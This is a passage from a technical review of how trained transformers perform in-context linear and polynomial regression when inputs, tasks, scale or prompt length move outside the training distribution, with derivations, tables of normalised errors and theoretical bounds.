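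The layer can still store only one fixed number per coordinate. Call it $s$. If the variance of a coordinate in the current prompt is $\lambda$, a long prompt leads the layer to estimate the coordinate's weight as $s\lambda$ times its true value. The coordinate then contributes $\lambda(s\lambda-1)^2$ to the average squared error. Minimising the expected value of this expression gives

$$s=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^3]}=\frac26=\frac13.$$

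The estimate is correct only for a coordinate whose variance is 3. For a given query and weight vector, the prediction averaged over the possible covariances is a third of the correct output. The model therefore fails even on prompts from its training distribution with unlimited demonstrations.

Training on varied inputs still helps. By the same expression, the normalised error on these prompts is 1/3 for the layer trained on varied inputs and 3 for a layer trained only on variance 1. If all the inputs double, the errors rise to 6.3 and 81. The layer trained on varied inputs learns only the best compromise between many covariances, because no fixed matrix is the inverse of them all.

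A deeper model can do better by using several steps to approximate the inverse covariance from the demonstrations. Bordelon and colleagues trained their stack on prompts whose covariance had the same set of variances each time but in randomly rotated directions. Storing an inverse no longer helped, and the layers learned ordinary gradient descent with the same step size $\eta$ in every direction. After $L$ layers, a fraction $(1-\eta\lambda)^L of the error remains in a direction with variance $\lambda$, so depth improved accuracy even with unlimited demonstrations. Experiments with softmax attention also showed a benefit from depth.

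This training makes the model robust to rotations, because each variance appeared in every direction across the training prompts. It does not protect the model against changes of scale, because the step size still suits the variances in those prompts. Suppose the largest variance and the step size are both 1. Doubling the inputs raises that variance to 4, and each layer then multiplies the error in that direction by −3, as in the model with a stored inverse.

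### Full transformers

Garg and colleagues trained their 20-dimensional model on inputs with variance 1 in every direction. If it worked like the linear layer, it would fail on any prompt whose inputs had a different covariance. They tested several such prompts, keeping the average squared length of the inputs the same as in training so that scale would not affect the comparison.

In one test, all the inputs lay in a random 10-dimensional subspace. In another, every demonstration's input had the same pattern of plus and minus signs, so they all lay in one orthant, the 20-dimensional counterpart of a quadrant. The query came from the usual distribution and almost always lay in a different orthant, so this test combines an input shift with a query shift. The last column of the table gives the normalised error that the linear formula predicts for a layer trained on the same inputs, with very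 long prompts in training and testing.

| Test prompts | Transformer, 20 demonstrations | Transformer, 40 demonstrations | Linear layer, unlimited demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.02 | 0.0006 | 0 |
| Inputs in a 10-dimensional subspace | 0.0014 | 0.00057 | 1 |
| Demonstrations in one orthant | 0.062 | 0.004 | 7.7 |

The transformer handles a change in the inputs that the linear layer cannot. In the subspace test, the inputs have variance 2 in ten directions and 0 in the others, so the linear layer would double every prediction, but the transformer was as accurate as on ordinary prompts. It also correctly handled the linear dependence among inputs that arises with more than ten demonstrations. This never occurs with 20 or fewer ordinary inputs. The transformer's early training included inputs with some coordinates set to zero, which might have helped, but Garg and colleagues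 saw no qualitative difference in robustness in a model trained without that gradual start.

Results were weaker with a skewed covariance, where the variance in the $i$-th direction was proportional to $1/i^2$. With the overall length held constant, the variances ranged from about 12.5 down to 0.03. The transformer matched least squares for the first ten demonstrations, but then its error stopped falling, while least squares went on to solve the problem exactly. The transformer still had less than half the error of the nearest-neighbour method in most cases, whereas the linear formula gives an error of about 84, nearly all of it from the direction with the largest variance.

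The shortness of the training prompts may explain much of this difference. Even if all the inputs come from one distribution, 40 random inputs in 20 dimensions do not spread out evenly. Their average square typically ranges from about 0.1 in some directions to 2.9 in others, and these directions change with every prompt. The linear layer assumes an even spread, which makes it less accurate. With 40 demonstrations in both training and testing, its normalised error on ordinary prompts is 0.34, compared with 0.0006 for the transformer. To be that accurate, the transformer has to correct for the spread of the inputs in each prompt. Short prompts thus expose it to mildly varied covariance even when the input distribution is fixed. Bordelon and colleagues' theory is consistent with this explanation, since with a fixed covariance it predicts a benefit from depth only when prompts are limited in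 length.

Changes in overall scale caused more trouble. Garg and colleagues multiplied all the inputs by a factor $c$ of 1/3, 1/2, 2 or 3 and reported the errors after 40 demonstrations. The errors are squared errors divided by 20, but Garg and colleagues do not say whether they also divided the errors in the scaled tests by $c^2$ to account for the change in the outputs. If they did not, the third column gives the normalised errors. The last column gives the linear formula's result for a layer trained and tested with 40 demonstrations.

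| Factor | Published error | Normalised error if the published figure ignores $c^2$ | Linear layer, 40 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.30 | 2.7 | 0.86 |
| 1/2 | 0.013 | 0.052 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.011 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.064 | 42 |

It is unclear whether the published figures are already normalised, and this affects whether enlarging or shrinking the inputs does more harm. If they are normalised, tripling the inputs does the most harm and leaves the model only moderately better than always answering zero. If they are not, tripling does limited harm, but shrinking the inputs to a third makes the model much worse than always answering zero.

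Some conclusions hold either way. Doubling the inputs raises the error at least eighteenfold from its original 0.0006, while least squares remains exact, so the model does not implement least squares. The predictions at this scale are still quite accurate, however, and far better than the linear layer's. (Scaling the weights by the same factors did less damage.)

Increasing model size improved robustness to only some shifts. Garg and colleagues compared models with 0.2, 1.2 and 9.5 million parameters on problems with 10 to 50 dimensions. Larger models usually had much lower errors in the skewed and orthant tests, even where they improved little on ordinary prompts. For scaled inputs, error showed no clear trend with model size. In 30 or more dimensions, errors in the skewed and orthant tests also varied considerably between random seeds.

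Query shifts produced the mildest effects, as the linear formula would suggest. When Garg and colleagues scaled only the query, the error barely rose for factors between a sixteenth and 2, and it grew slowly outside that range. The linear layer would tolerate any factor, so the full transformer is less robust in this one respect. In another test, the query repeated one of the demonstrations' inputs, and the error after ten demonstrations was 0.001, whereas an ordinary query would give about 0.5. The model evidently matched the query to that demonstration and used its output.

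Ahuja and Lopez-Paz shifted the mean of the inputs by 2 and 4. They compared a transformer with a simpler set-based network, which applies the same small feed-forward network to each demonstration separately and then pools the results. Both learned in context on ordinary prompts, though the transformer followed least squares more closely. The transformer was also more robust to mild shifts, but both models lost much of their ability under severe ones. Attention, or something that accompanies it in a transformer, therefore seems to widen the range of inputs a model can handle, but that range is still limited.

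Other researchers emphasise different parts of this pattern. *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023) reports that models trained on mixtures of regression problems tolerate small input shifts. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, stress that transformers fail after shifts that do not affect least squares. These findings are compatible because a model can correct for a moderate change in its inputs using a method that works only near the training distribution.

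### What varied training inputs buy

If the limits come from training, then training on different inputs should change them. In *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty*, Cao, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained a model the same size as Garg and colleagues' for 500,000 steps, replacing the usual Gaussian inputs. In one experiment, the inputs came from a Gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 1, which is skewed, never negative and has a mean of 2. In another, each input was 0.4 times the previous one plus fresh Gaussian noise, so neighbouring inputs were correlated.

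In both cases the transformer's error was close to that of least squares and ridge regression. The same was true for four other settings of the Gamma distribution, and when the link between neighbouring inputs was 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Cao and colleagues call this "feature distribution shift", but they trained and tested each model on the same kind of input, so there was no input shift in the sense used here. The experiments show that in-context learning does not require Gaussian inputs, but they did not test whether a model trained on Gaussian inputs can handle Gamma inputs. Cao and colleagues' conclusion that transformers are less sensitive than classical methods to the geometry of the inputs also goes beyond these results, because the transformer and the classical methods had similar errors.

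The transformer gained an advantage when the weights came from some other distributions. With exponentially distributed weights, which are always positive, it had a lower error than least squares, ridge regression and methods that minimise absolute errors, for up to about 30 demonstrations. With weights from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric but has heavier tails than a Gaussian, the advantage disappeared by about 25 demonstrations. The transformer had no advantage with weight vectors of fixed length and random direction.

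Cao and colleagues interpret this as the model inferring the distribution of the weights from the prompt. A simpler explanation is that a model trained on positive weights can learn that weights are positive, which helps most when there are too few demonstrations to determine the weights. Least squares does not assume that weights are positive. When the weights point in random directions, the model has no comparable pattern to learn.

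The last experiment in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* comes closest to measuring the benefit of variety. It uses the GPT-2-type models, trained on 20-dimensional problems, whose errors spiked on over-long prompts. Some were trained only on inputs with variance 1, and others on inputs with the exponentially distributed variances on which the linear layer had failed. The test prompts also had exponentially distributed variances, multiplied by 1, 4 or 9, which corresponds to multiplying the inputs by 1, 2 or 3.

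At the original scale, even the models trained on a fixed covariance succeeded, unlike the linear layer, but they failed at 4 and 9 times the variance. The models trained on varied covariances did better there, and longer training prompts reduced their errors further, but they still did worse than least squares at 9 times the variance.

The improvement may have stopped because very large variances were rare in training. Under the exponential distribution, about three training prompts in ten contain at least one coordinate with a variance above 4, but only about one in 400 contains a coordinate with a variance above 9, which is the average in the most extreme test. Varied training inputs therefore seem to improve robustness roughly in proportion to the range they cover. A full transformer can gain substantially from them because it can adjust its calculation to the prompt, but neither kind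 of training produced a model that works at every scale, as least squares does.

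## Why accuracy can collapse outside the training range

The linear layer in the previous section fails when the inputs grow, but not when the task's weights do. Its prediction is proportional to the demonstrated outputs, so if every weight triples, both the outputs and the prediction triple. As Zhang, Frei and Bartlett point out in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, this works for any weight vector, however large. A full transformer often handles scaled tasks worse than the linear layer does, even though it coped better with changed inputs.

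### From matching least squares to running it

The expectation that a transformer will be robust usually rests on an argument like this:

1. On prompts like those in training, the transformer's predictions match those of least squares.
2. The transformer therefore runs least squares, or an equivalent algorithm.
3. Least squares is accurate at any scale.
4. The transformer will therefore be accurate at any scale.

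There is strong evidence that the model's predictions match those of least squares on these prompts, and least squares stays accurate at any scale because multiplying all the outputs by ten multiplies the estimated weights by ten. But the match is weak evidence that the model runs the least squares algorithm, since Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's analysis implies that any sufficiently flexible model should match least squares on these prompts.

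Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, give the same warning about their own results. They trained transformers to predict both an output and its uncertainty, and proved that such models come close to the best possible accuracy in training conditions. But they add that neither the proof nor tests in those conditions show that the model carries out the optimal method's calculation, or that it would match that method elsewhere. (Adversarial prompts provide separate evidence, since attacks designed against a transformer often fail against least squares, and the reverse.)

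Changing the scale of the tasks directly tests whether a transformer is running least squares. If the model matches least squares under training conditions but fails on larger tasks, it was not running least squares, or at least not through to its output.

### Scaling the tasks

Naim and colleagues ran this test on polynomials to see whether transformers meet the stricter of their two definitions of in-context learning, which requires accuracy on all tasks and queries, not just those drawn from the training distribution. They trained a separate 12-layer transformer for each degree from 1 to 6, drawing inputs and coefficients uniformly from −1 to 1. In the tests, inputs stayed in this range, but coefficients ranged from −σ to σ. They averaged the errors over prompts containing from the fewest demonstrations that determine the polynomial up to 40.

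For straight lines, $f(x)=a+bx$, the squared error rose from 0.000009 at σ = 1 to 0.62 at σ = 3 and 27 at σ = 10, partly because the outputs grew too. The mean squared output is

$$\mathbb{E}[a^2]+\mathbb{E}[b^2]\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]=\frac{\sigma^2}{3}+\frac{\sigma^2}{3}\cdot\frac13=\frac{4\sigma^2}{9}.$$

Dividing by this quantity gives the normalised errors below. The transformer's errors differ slightly from the sampled values given earlier. Kernel ridge regression and Nadaraya–Watson regression are both kernel methods, which rely on how similar the query is to the demonstrated inputs. Kernel ridge regression fits a combination of similarity functions, with a penalty on large coefficients.

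| Normalised error | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.00002 | 0.023 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Nadaraya–Watson | 0.052 | 0.051 | 0.068 | 0.067 | 0.062 |
| Kernel ridge, Gaussian similarity | 0.0045 | 0.0045 | 0.0055 | 0.0051 | 0.0052 |
| Kernel ridge, polynomial similarity | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.00006 | 0.00005 |
| Least squares | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

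The kernel methods' errors hardly change once normalised, although Naim and colleagues describe these methods as degrading smoothly. All three methods are linear in the demonstrated outputs, so scaling the outputs scales the predictions and errors by the same factor. The contrast with the transformer is therefore sharper than it appears from the raw errors. Between σ = 2 and σ = 3, the transformer becomes less accurate than simple local averaging.

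Naim and colleagues' term "cliff" fits some polynomial degrees better than others. When the range doubled, the error rose a thousandfold for straight lines, but for degrees 5 and 6 it rose only from about 0.002 to 0.01, which doesn't meet the definition of collapse. At σ = 10, all six models had errors between 0.53 and 0.68, so the size of the increase depends largely on how small the model's error was in training conditions.

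The same is true of a harder experiment with 10-dimensional inputs, where the tasks were small random neural networks. The normalised error was already 0.23 in training conditions, and it climbed gradually to 0.79 as the outputs grew tenfold. Widening the range of the inputs raised the error faster, to 0.77 at three times the training range.

### A milder result with Gaussian tasks

Garg and colleagues had earlier found their model "relatively robust" to scaled weight vectors. The errors after 40 demonstrations were 0.0012, 0.0008, 0.0016 and 0.0278 when they multiplied the weights by 1/3, 1/2, 2 and 3, compared with 0.0006 at the original scale. As with the scaled inputs, it is unclear whether they adjusted the errors for the change in the outputs. The normalised error at three times the scale is 0.028 if they did and 0.003 if they did not. Both are well below the 0.16 in the table.

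The training distributions probably explain much of the difference. In the straight-line experiment, no training output can exceed 2 in absolute value. At σ = 2, one test output in eight does, and at σ = 3 more than a third do. Gaussian weights and inputs have no such limit. In 20 dimensions the outputs have a standard deviation of about 4.5, but the largest of the 1.3 billion or so in Garg and colleagues' training run would be around 35. Tripling the weights would push only about one output in a hundred beyond that. The straight-line errors also average in prompts with as few as two demonstrations, whereas Garg and colleagues' figures are for 40.

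*Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (Naim, Fouilhé and Asher, 2024) helps to separate these factors because it combines straight lines with Gaussian training data. When the standard deviation of the coefficients was three times its training value, the paper's 12-layer model had a squared error of 0.3, compared with 19.2 for always answering zero. The normalised error of about 0.016 is between the two possible values for Garg and colleagues' model, so the number of dimensions seems to matter less than the shape of the training distribution. At ten times the training scale, however, the normalised error was 0.37. Garg and colleagues tested only up to three times the training scale, so their model might also have failed at larger scales.

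Depth helped in this experiment. At three times the training scale, the normalised error was about 0.27 for a model with one layer and one head, and 0.01 for an 18-layer model. But the 18-layer model's error rose to 0.32 at ten times the training scale.

### A ceiling on the output

Naim, Fouilhé and Asher noticed that their models' predictions levelled off. They trained one model on inputs and coefficients between −5 and 5, so the largest possible output was 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. When the demonstrations came from the line $f(x)=9x$, the predictions followed the line up to about 30 and then stayed there. For still larger values of $f(x)$, the predictions became erratic but remained between −30 and 30. The researchers call these limits "boundary values" and suggest that the model memorises the largest and smallest outputs in its training data.

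The predictions of their Gaussian-trained model levelled off at about ±13.7. Fewer than one in a million training outputs lies beyond that range, but a run of 1.3 billion examples still includes several hundred of them. The limit therefore seems to lie where training examples become very rare, not at the exact maximum.

A calculation suggests that levelling off could account for most of the error on scaled straight lines. A method that finds the right answer by least squares, then limits it to the range −2 to 2, would have a normalised error of 0.023 at σ = 2, 0.11 at σ = 3, 0.31 at σ = 5 and 0.58 at σ = 10. The transformer's errors were 0.023, 0.16, 0.39 and 0.61. Training would not penalise this method, as in the earlier example of a model that cuts off large outputs.

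Part of the ceiling comes from the layer normalisation that GPT-type models apply just before they read off the prediction. Suppose the final vector $z$ has $d$ entries, mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$. With $\varepsilon$ for a small constant that prevents division by zero, the squared length after normalisation is

$$\frac{\sum_i (z_i-\mu)^2}{s^2+\varepsilon}=\frac{d\,s^2}{s^2+\varepsilon}\le d,$$

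however large $z$ was. The learned rescaling that follows multiplies the entries by fixed numbers and adds fixed numbers, so the length still has an upper limit. The prediction is a fixed linear function of this vector. There is therefore some number $B$ that no prediction can exceed in size, whatever the prompt.

Every non-constant polynomial eventually exceeds $B$, so a model of this type cannot meet Naim and colleagues' stricter definition if queries can be arbitrarily large. Normalisation inside the layers does not bound the output this way, because residual connections carry the unnormalised vectors past it. But the theorem gives no value for $B$, which could be far larger than any output in the experiments.

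Naim and colleagues removed the final normalisation to test whether it was merely capping a correct calculation. Removing it from a finished model raised the squared error to 434 even on ordinary prompts, but this result means little because the model's last step had never been trained on unnormalised vectors. Training a new model without final normalisation was a better test. The new model was as accurate as the original in training conditions and failed in much the same way outside them, with a normalised error of 0.16 at σ = 3 and 0.81 at σ = 10. The bound imposed by normalisation therefore does not cause the failure at these scales, although the new model may have learned a similar cap during training.

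Naim and colleagues also measured how predictions respond when all the demonstrated outputs are multiplied by $\alpha$. If $\hat y_\alpha$ is the new prediction and $\hat y_1$ the original, the scale-response ratio is

$$r(\alpha)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|\hat y_\alpha|}{\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,|\hat y_1|}.$$

The ratio of the growth in the average size of the predictions to the growth in the outputs equals 1 for least squares. If the outputs grow tenfold but the average size of the predictions rises only from 0.5 to 1.5, the ratio is 0.3. For the transformers with and without final normalisation, the ratio fell well below 1 as $\alpha$ grew. A ratio of 1 would not prove that a model is accurate, since local averaging also achieves it, but a low ratio does rule out least squares, at least at the output.

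Capping cannot be the whole explanation. Naim and colleagues also trained a model on inputs between 0 and 1 and tested it on inputs between −1 and 0. Its accuracy dropped sharply, although the new inputs were no larger in magnitude than the old ones. If the coefficients came from the usual range, the correct outputs were no larger either, so a capped version of least squares would have made no errors.

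### Attention that narrows

Naim and colleagues' second proposed cause is that attention concentrates on a few positions, so the model loses most of the information in the demonstrations. Suppose a head compares the query with 40 positions, and one score exceeds all the others by a gap $\Delta$, while the others are equal. Softmax then gives the leading position a weight of

$$\frac{1}{1+39\,e^{-\Delta}}.$$

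The effective context size, $1/\sum_j a_j^2$, measures how widely the weights $a_j$ are spread. It is 40 if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single position has all the weight.

| Score gap $\Delta$ | Weight of the leading position | Effective context size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 7.9 |
| 6 | 0.91 | 1.2 |

Multiplying all the scores also multiplies the gap between them, so a head that used nearly the whole prompt at one scale may use almost none of it at another. Naim and colleagues measured this in the first layer of the straight-line model. The gap grew as the query moved outside its training range, and at nine times that range the effective context size had fallen to about 1.8 positions. That is less than one demonstration, which occupies two positions (an input and an output), and it takes two demonstrations to determine a straight line.

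They also analysed how a single attention layer without normalisation behaves when the query is very large. A head's score between the query $x$ and a token of value $t$ is $c\,x\,t$, where $c$ is a learned constant, and its score between the query and itself is $c\,x^2$. With $c=1$, a query of 10 scores 100 with itself and only 20 with a token of value 2, so the head attends almost entirely to the query. If $c$ is negative, the head attends to the most extreme token instead. As $x$ grows, the layer's output approaches a straight line in $x$. The values in the demonstrations should determine the slope of this line, but the slope depends instead on the learned weights and the length of the prompt.

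This analysis may explain why predictions for extremely large queries settle at values that have little to do with the task. In one version of the straight-line model, predictions approached −0.39 for large positive queries and 0.15 for large negative ones, both well inside the range of training outputs.

The evidence that this narrowing explains the collapse on scaled tasks is weaker. Naim and colleagues measured the narrowing by moving the query while keeping the demonstrations as they were in training, but the collapse in the first table came from larger coefficients, with the queries unchanged. Larger coefficients produce larger outputs in the prompt, which might also widen the score gaps, but Naim and colleagues' measurements don't test this.

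### Repairs that failed, and one that worked

If narrow attention caused the failure, spreading it should help. To test this, Naim and colleagues divided the attention scores by a temperature, both in the already trained model and throughout the training of a new one. They also trained models with other attention rules. Sparsemax and entmax resemble softmax but can give some positions a weight of exactly zero, while linear attention and CosFormer don't use softmax. The table gives normalised errors, calculated as before.

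| Straight-line model | σ = 1 | σ = 3 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 0.00002 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Trained without final normalisation | 0.00001 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Scores halved after training | 0.0005 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Trained with a temperature | 0.00002 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Linear attention | 0.00002 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Sparsemax | 0.0002 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Entmax | 0.00001 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
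| CosFormer | 0.00002 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| Set-based network, no attention | 0.0002 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Transformer with built-in ridge regression | 0.0016 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |

None of the changes to attention made much difference. This is consistent with Demir and Doğan's success with temperature in the previous section, because they were correcting for a change in the inputs. In their formula, the best temperature does not depend on the size of the weights when the outputs contain no noise. The failure of linear attention is also consistent with the theory of the single linear layer. Replacing softmax inside a 12-layer transformer leaves other non-linear steps in place, so the transformer's predictions need not be proportional to the outputs.

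The set-based network's failure is the most informative because neither of the proposed causes can affect it. Like the network Ahuja and Lopez-Paz tested, it pools the demonstrations without attention, and it also has no normalisation. It was almost as accurate as the transformer in training conditions but considerably worse outside them. Naim and colleagues attribute the collapse to the transformer's structure, but this result suggests that, more generally, a flexible network trained only on a limited range will not necessarily continue the right function beyond it. Normalisation and attention may influence how a transformer fails without causing the failure.

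Changes to the training scheme did not help much either. Naim and colleagues trained for longer, showed the model constants and slopes separately, varied the order in which different degrees appeared, and replaced the linear maps at the model's input and output with small networks. They also divided the outputs in each prompt by their scale, then multiplied the prediction by that scale. This should make the normalised error the same at every scale, and it improved accuracy far from the training range. But the squared error in training conditions rose from 0.000009 to 0.10, a normalised error of about 0.23.

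The hybrid in the last row succeeded because its designers built in the missing property. A transformer receives only the inputs and converts each into 16 features. A ridge regression then fits the demonstrated outputs to these features and makes the prediction. The prediction is therefore proportional to the outputs, so the normalised error stays constant as the tasks grow. (Looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly, have only the repetition built in and must learn the step during training.) The hybrid is less precise in training conditions, where its error was about 80 times the original transformer's. Its designers must also know in advance that ridge regression suits the problem, and the design gives no guarantee if the inputs change, because the features still come from a trained transformer.

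The other option is to train on a wider range. When inputs and coefficients both came from between −5 and 5 in training, the normalised error at σ = 10 fell from 0.61 to 0.04. With a training range of −10 to 10, it fell to 0.01. However, widening the range reduced accuracy at small σ. At σ = 1, the normalised error was 0.02 for the model trained on −5 to 5 and 0.29 for the model trained on −10 to 10. A model trained on values between −100 and 100 did far worse than always answering zero at every σ from 1 to 10.

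Naim, Fouilhé and Asher had already described this as a dilemma between precision and range. The loss function explains much of it. Training minimises absolute squared error, so large outputs dominate the loss. With a range of ±100, the mean squared output in training is about 11 million. The model's squared error at σ = 1 is 2,218, which is about 5,000 times the mean squared output of the small tasks but 0.0002 of the mean squared output in training. For the ranges ±5 and ±10, the corresponding fraction is about 0.0001. Relative to the outputs they were trained on, the three wide-range models are about equally precise. A loss that measured relative error might therefore ease the dilemma, though these experiments did not include one.

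The results for the wider ranges are further evidence that capping is not the only problem. One model was trained on values between −5 and 5, which gave outputs of up to 30. When tested at σ = 10 with inputs between −1 and 1, its normalised error was more than ten times its error at σ = 5, even though no correct output exceeded 20. Coefficients unlike those in training therefore cause some error even when the outputs are no larger than those in training.

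### Prompts longer than those in training

The error spike on over-long prompts has a more specific cause and is easier to fix. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett suspected the untrained position vectors. If they were right, a model without position vectors should do better on these prompts.

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, found that removing the position vectors greatly improved accuracy on regression prompts longer than those in training and left accuracy at the training lengths virtually unchanged. This held for both ordinary linear functions and sparse ones, in which most weights are zero. Liu, Cai and colleagues saw a similarly large benefit in their models that also predict uncertainty.

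A transformer can match each output with its input without position vectors because the mask that hides later positions also provides information about position. The first position can draw only on itself, the second on two positions, and so on, so the model can infer where each item is. It needs little more than this in regression, where the order of the demonstrations does not matter. Position vectors may even do some harm on prompts of familiar length. *Impact of Positional Encoding* (2025) found in its regression experiments that trainable position vectors widened the gap between training error and error on new data at every prompt length tested.

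The benefit extends beyond regression. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) compares several ways of encoding position in GPT-style models trained from scratch on various tasks. Models with no positional encoding handled longer sequences best. But errors on longer sequences can remain even when a model has trained on every position. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) studies transformers that simulate automata, simple machines that change state with each symbol they read. Randomly shifting the positions during training exposed the model to every position used in the tests. This improved accuracy on longer sequences but did not make it perfect, and neither did removing the encodings.

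## How much error a small shift can cause in theory

Experiments measure a model's error at a few chosen shifts, whereas theorems can cover every shift up to a given size. Some theorems guarantee that a small shift causes only a small increase in error, but others show that a model with perfect accuracy in training can fail badly when only a tiny fraction of its test prompts are unfamiliar. Whether these results conflict depends on the constants in the guarantees and how those constants grow with the number of layers.

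### Error in proportion to the shift

Liu and colleagues measure a shift by the two-level Wasserstein distance described earlier, the smallest average distance that the training tasks must move to become the test tasks. Call the two collections of tasks $P$ and $Q$, the distance between them $W(P,Q)$, and the average loss of a model $f$ on each collection $R_P(f)$ and $R_Q(f)$. Their theorem states that

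$$|R_P(f)-R_Q(f)|\le C\,W(P,Q),\qquad C=L_\ell\left(L_f+\sqrt2\,\max\{1,L_f\}\right).$$

The numbers $L_\ell$ and $L_f$ are Lipschitz constants, upper limits on how fast one quantity can change with another. $L_\ell$ limits how fast the loss can change with the prediction and the correct output, and $L_f$ limits how fast the prediction can change with the demonstrations and the query.

The proof pairs each training task with the test task it moves to. If the two tasks are a distance $D$ apart, their demonstrations, queries and correct outputs differ by about $D$ on average, so the loss changes by at most $C$ times $D$. Averaging over all the pairs gives the theorem.

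The theorem requires inputs and outputs to stay within a bounded region, because squared error has no finite Lipschitz constant on an unbounded region. Strictly speaking, this excludes Gaussian data. Liu and colleagues prove that softmax transformers without position vectors or layer normalisation have a finite $L_f$ if their weights are finite and their internal vectors also stay within the bounded region.

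A further theorem covers a model trained on $T$ tasks with $N$ examples each and tested with $k$ demonstrations. If an input and its output together contain $n$ numbers, the model's excess error is at most a constant times

$$C\,W(P,Q)+\frac{1}{T^{1/s}}+\frac{1}{N^{1/n}}+\frac{1}{k^{1/n}},$$

where $s$ measures the complexity of the collection of training tasks. More data and more demonstrations reduce the other terms but leave the shift term unchanged. The other terms can also shrink very slowly. For 20-dimensional regression, the term in $k$ falls by only 16 per cent between one demonstration and 40, whereas the error of Garg and colleagues' transformer fell almost to zero.

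The guarantee limits the absolute increase in error, so it does not rule out a collapse, meaning a large relative increase. In Naim and colleagues' straight-line experiment, doubling the range of the coefficients moves the tasks by a distance of 5/9. The squared error rose more than a thousandfold, but only from 0.000009 to about 0.04. A constant of 0.07 in the guarantee would allow this increase.

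The constant in the theorem is much larger. With outputs between −4 and 4, squared error has $L_\ell=16$, so $C$ is at least 23 for any model, and the theorem allows the error to rise by about 12.6. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.8, so the guarantee would be useless at this shift even for a model that meets all the assumptions.

### A bound that improves with model size

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, consider an adversary who may choose any distribution of tasks within a Wasserstein distance $r$ of the expected one. Their model is a single layer of linear self-attention. The weight vectors are Gaussian in training, and the inputs have variance 1 in training and testing. They bound the worst-case error by

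$$R_0+C_1\,r\sqrt{\frac dm}+C_2\,\frac{r^2}{\sqrt N}+O\!\left(\frac1N\right),$$

where $R_0$ is the error without the adversary, $d$ is the dimension of the inputs, $m$ is the dimension of an attention head and $N$ is the number of demonstrations. The term in $r$ comes from moving the mean of the tasks, and the term in $r^2$ from spreading them out. From this they conclude that the largest tolerable shift grows with $\sqrt m$, and that the number of extra demonstrations needed to withstand a shift grows with $r^2$.

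The proof assumes that the trained layer performs ridge regression. This contradicts the one-layer formula in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, in which the layer uses a stored matrix instead of inverting one computed from the prompt. Zhang and colleagues verified their derivation in Lean, a program that checks proofs, but this shows only that the result follows from the assumptions.

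The benefit of larger heads does not follow from the ridge regression formula, which does not contain $m$. The factor $\sqrt{d/m}$ has to come from an additional assumption about how a model's sensitivity changes with head size. The bound also covers only changes in the tasks, not the changes in the inputs that can make a single linear layer fail.

Zhang and colleagues also tested language models by flipping the labels of some demonstrations. With eight demonstrations, the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters kept its accuracy above 70 per cent until about 44 per cent of the labels were wrong. The threshold was about 51 per cent for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 59 per cent for 3 billion and 47 per cent for 7 billion. These three larger models have the same head dimension, so head dimension cannot explain the differences between them. A model that followed mostly wrong labels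 would get most answers wrong, so high accuracy at that point suggests that the model is relying on what it learned about the labels in training.

### Why a deep linear model cannot cover every scale

The counterexamples come from Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*. They mostly study linear attention layers in a restricted form, in which each layer updates the outputs but leaves the inputs unchanged. Suppose the inputs are single numbers and $v$ is the mean square of the demonstrated inputs. After $L$ layers with learned step sizes $a_1,\dots,a_L$, the remaining error, as a fraction of the correct output, is

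$$(1-a_1v)(1-a_2v)\cdots(1-a_Lv).$$

One layer gives the exact answer only at $v = 1/a_1$. Two layers can be exact at two values of $v$, and $L$ layers at most $L$ values.

Multiplying the inputs and outputs of all the demonstrations by $\gamma$, while leaving the query unchanged, doesn't change the task or the correct answer. But the model's prediction is a polynomial in $\gamma^2$ of degree at most $L$, and it equals zero when $\gamma$ is zero. Such a polynomial cannot rise from zero to the correct answer and then stay close to it over a wide range. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that, for any weights and any prompt, some $\gamma$ between 1 and $36L^2$ gives a relative error of at least a quarter, or a normalised error of at least 1/16.

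The proof uses Chebyshev polynomials, which stay as close to zero over an interval as their degree permits. If a model did better at every scale, subtracting the Chebyshev polynomial from the model's error polynomial would leave a polynomial with more roots than its degree allows.

The same comparison gives the best result that any choice of weights can achieve. If $\gamma$ ranges from 1 to $c$, the largest relative error in that range is at least

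$$\frac{2}{q^L+q^{-L}},\qquad q=\frac{c+1}{c-1}.$$

| Layers | $c=2$ | $c=3$ | $c=10$ | $c=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.9998 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.997 |
| 12 | 0.000004 | 0.0005 | 0.18 | 0.97 |

The range in the theorem is therefore much wider than necessary. For 12 layers, $36L^2$ is 5,184, but even with the best weights the error reaches a quarter somewhere between 1 and about 12.

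Extra layers reduce the error considerably if their weights suit the whole range of input scales. Bordelon and colleagues' four-layer model, trained at a single scale, has a normalised error of 6,561 when the inputs double. Four layers with different step sizes could keep the normalised error below about 0.0006 at every scale from 1 to 2. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that the number of layers needed grows with the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest input variance.

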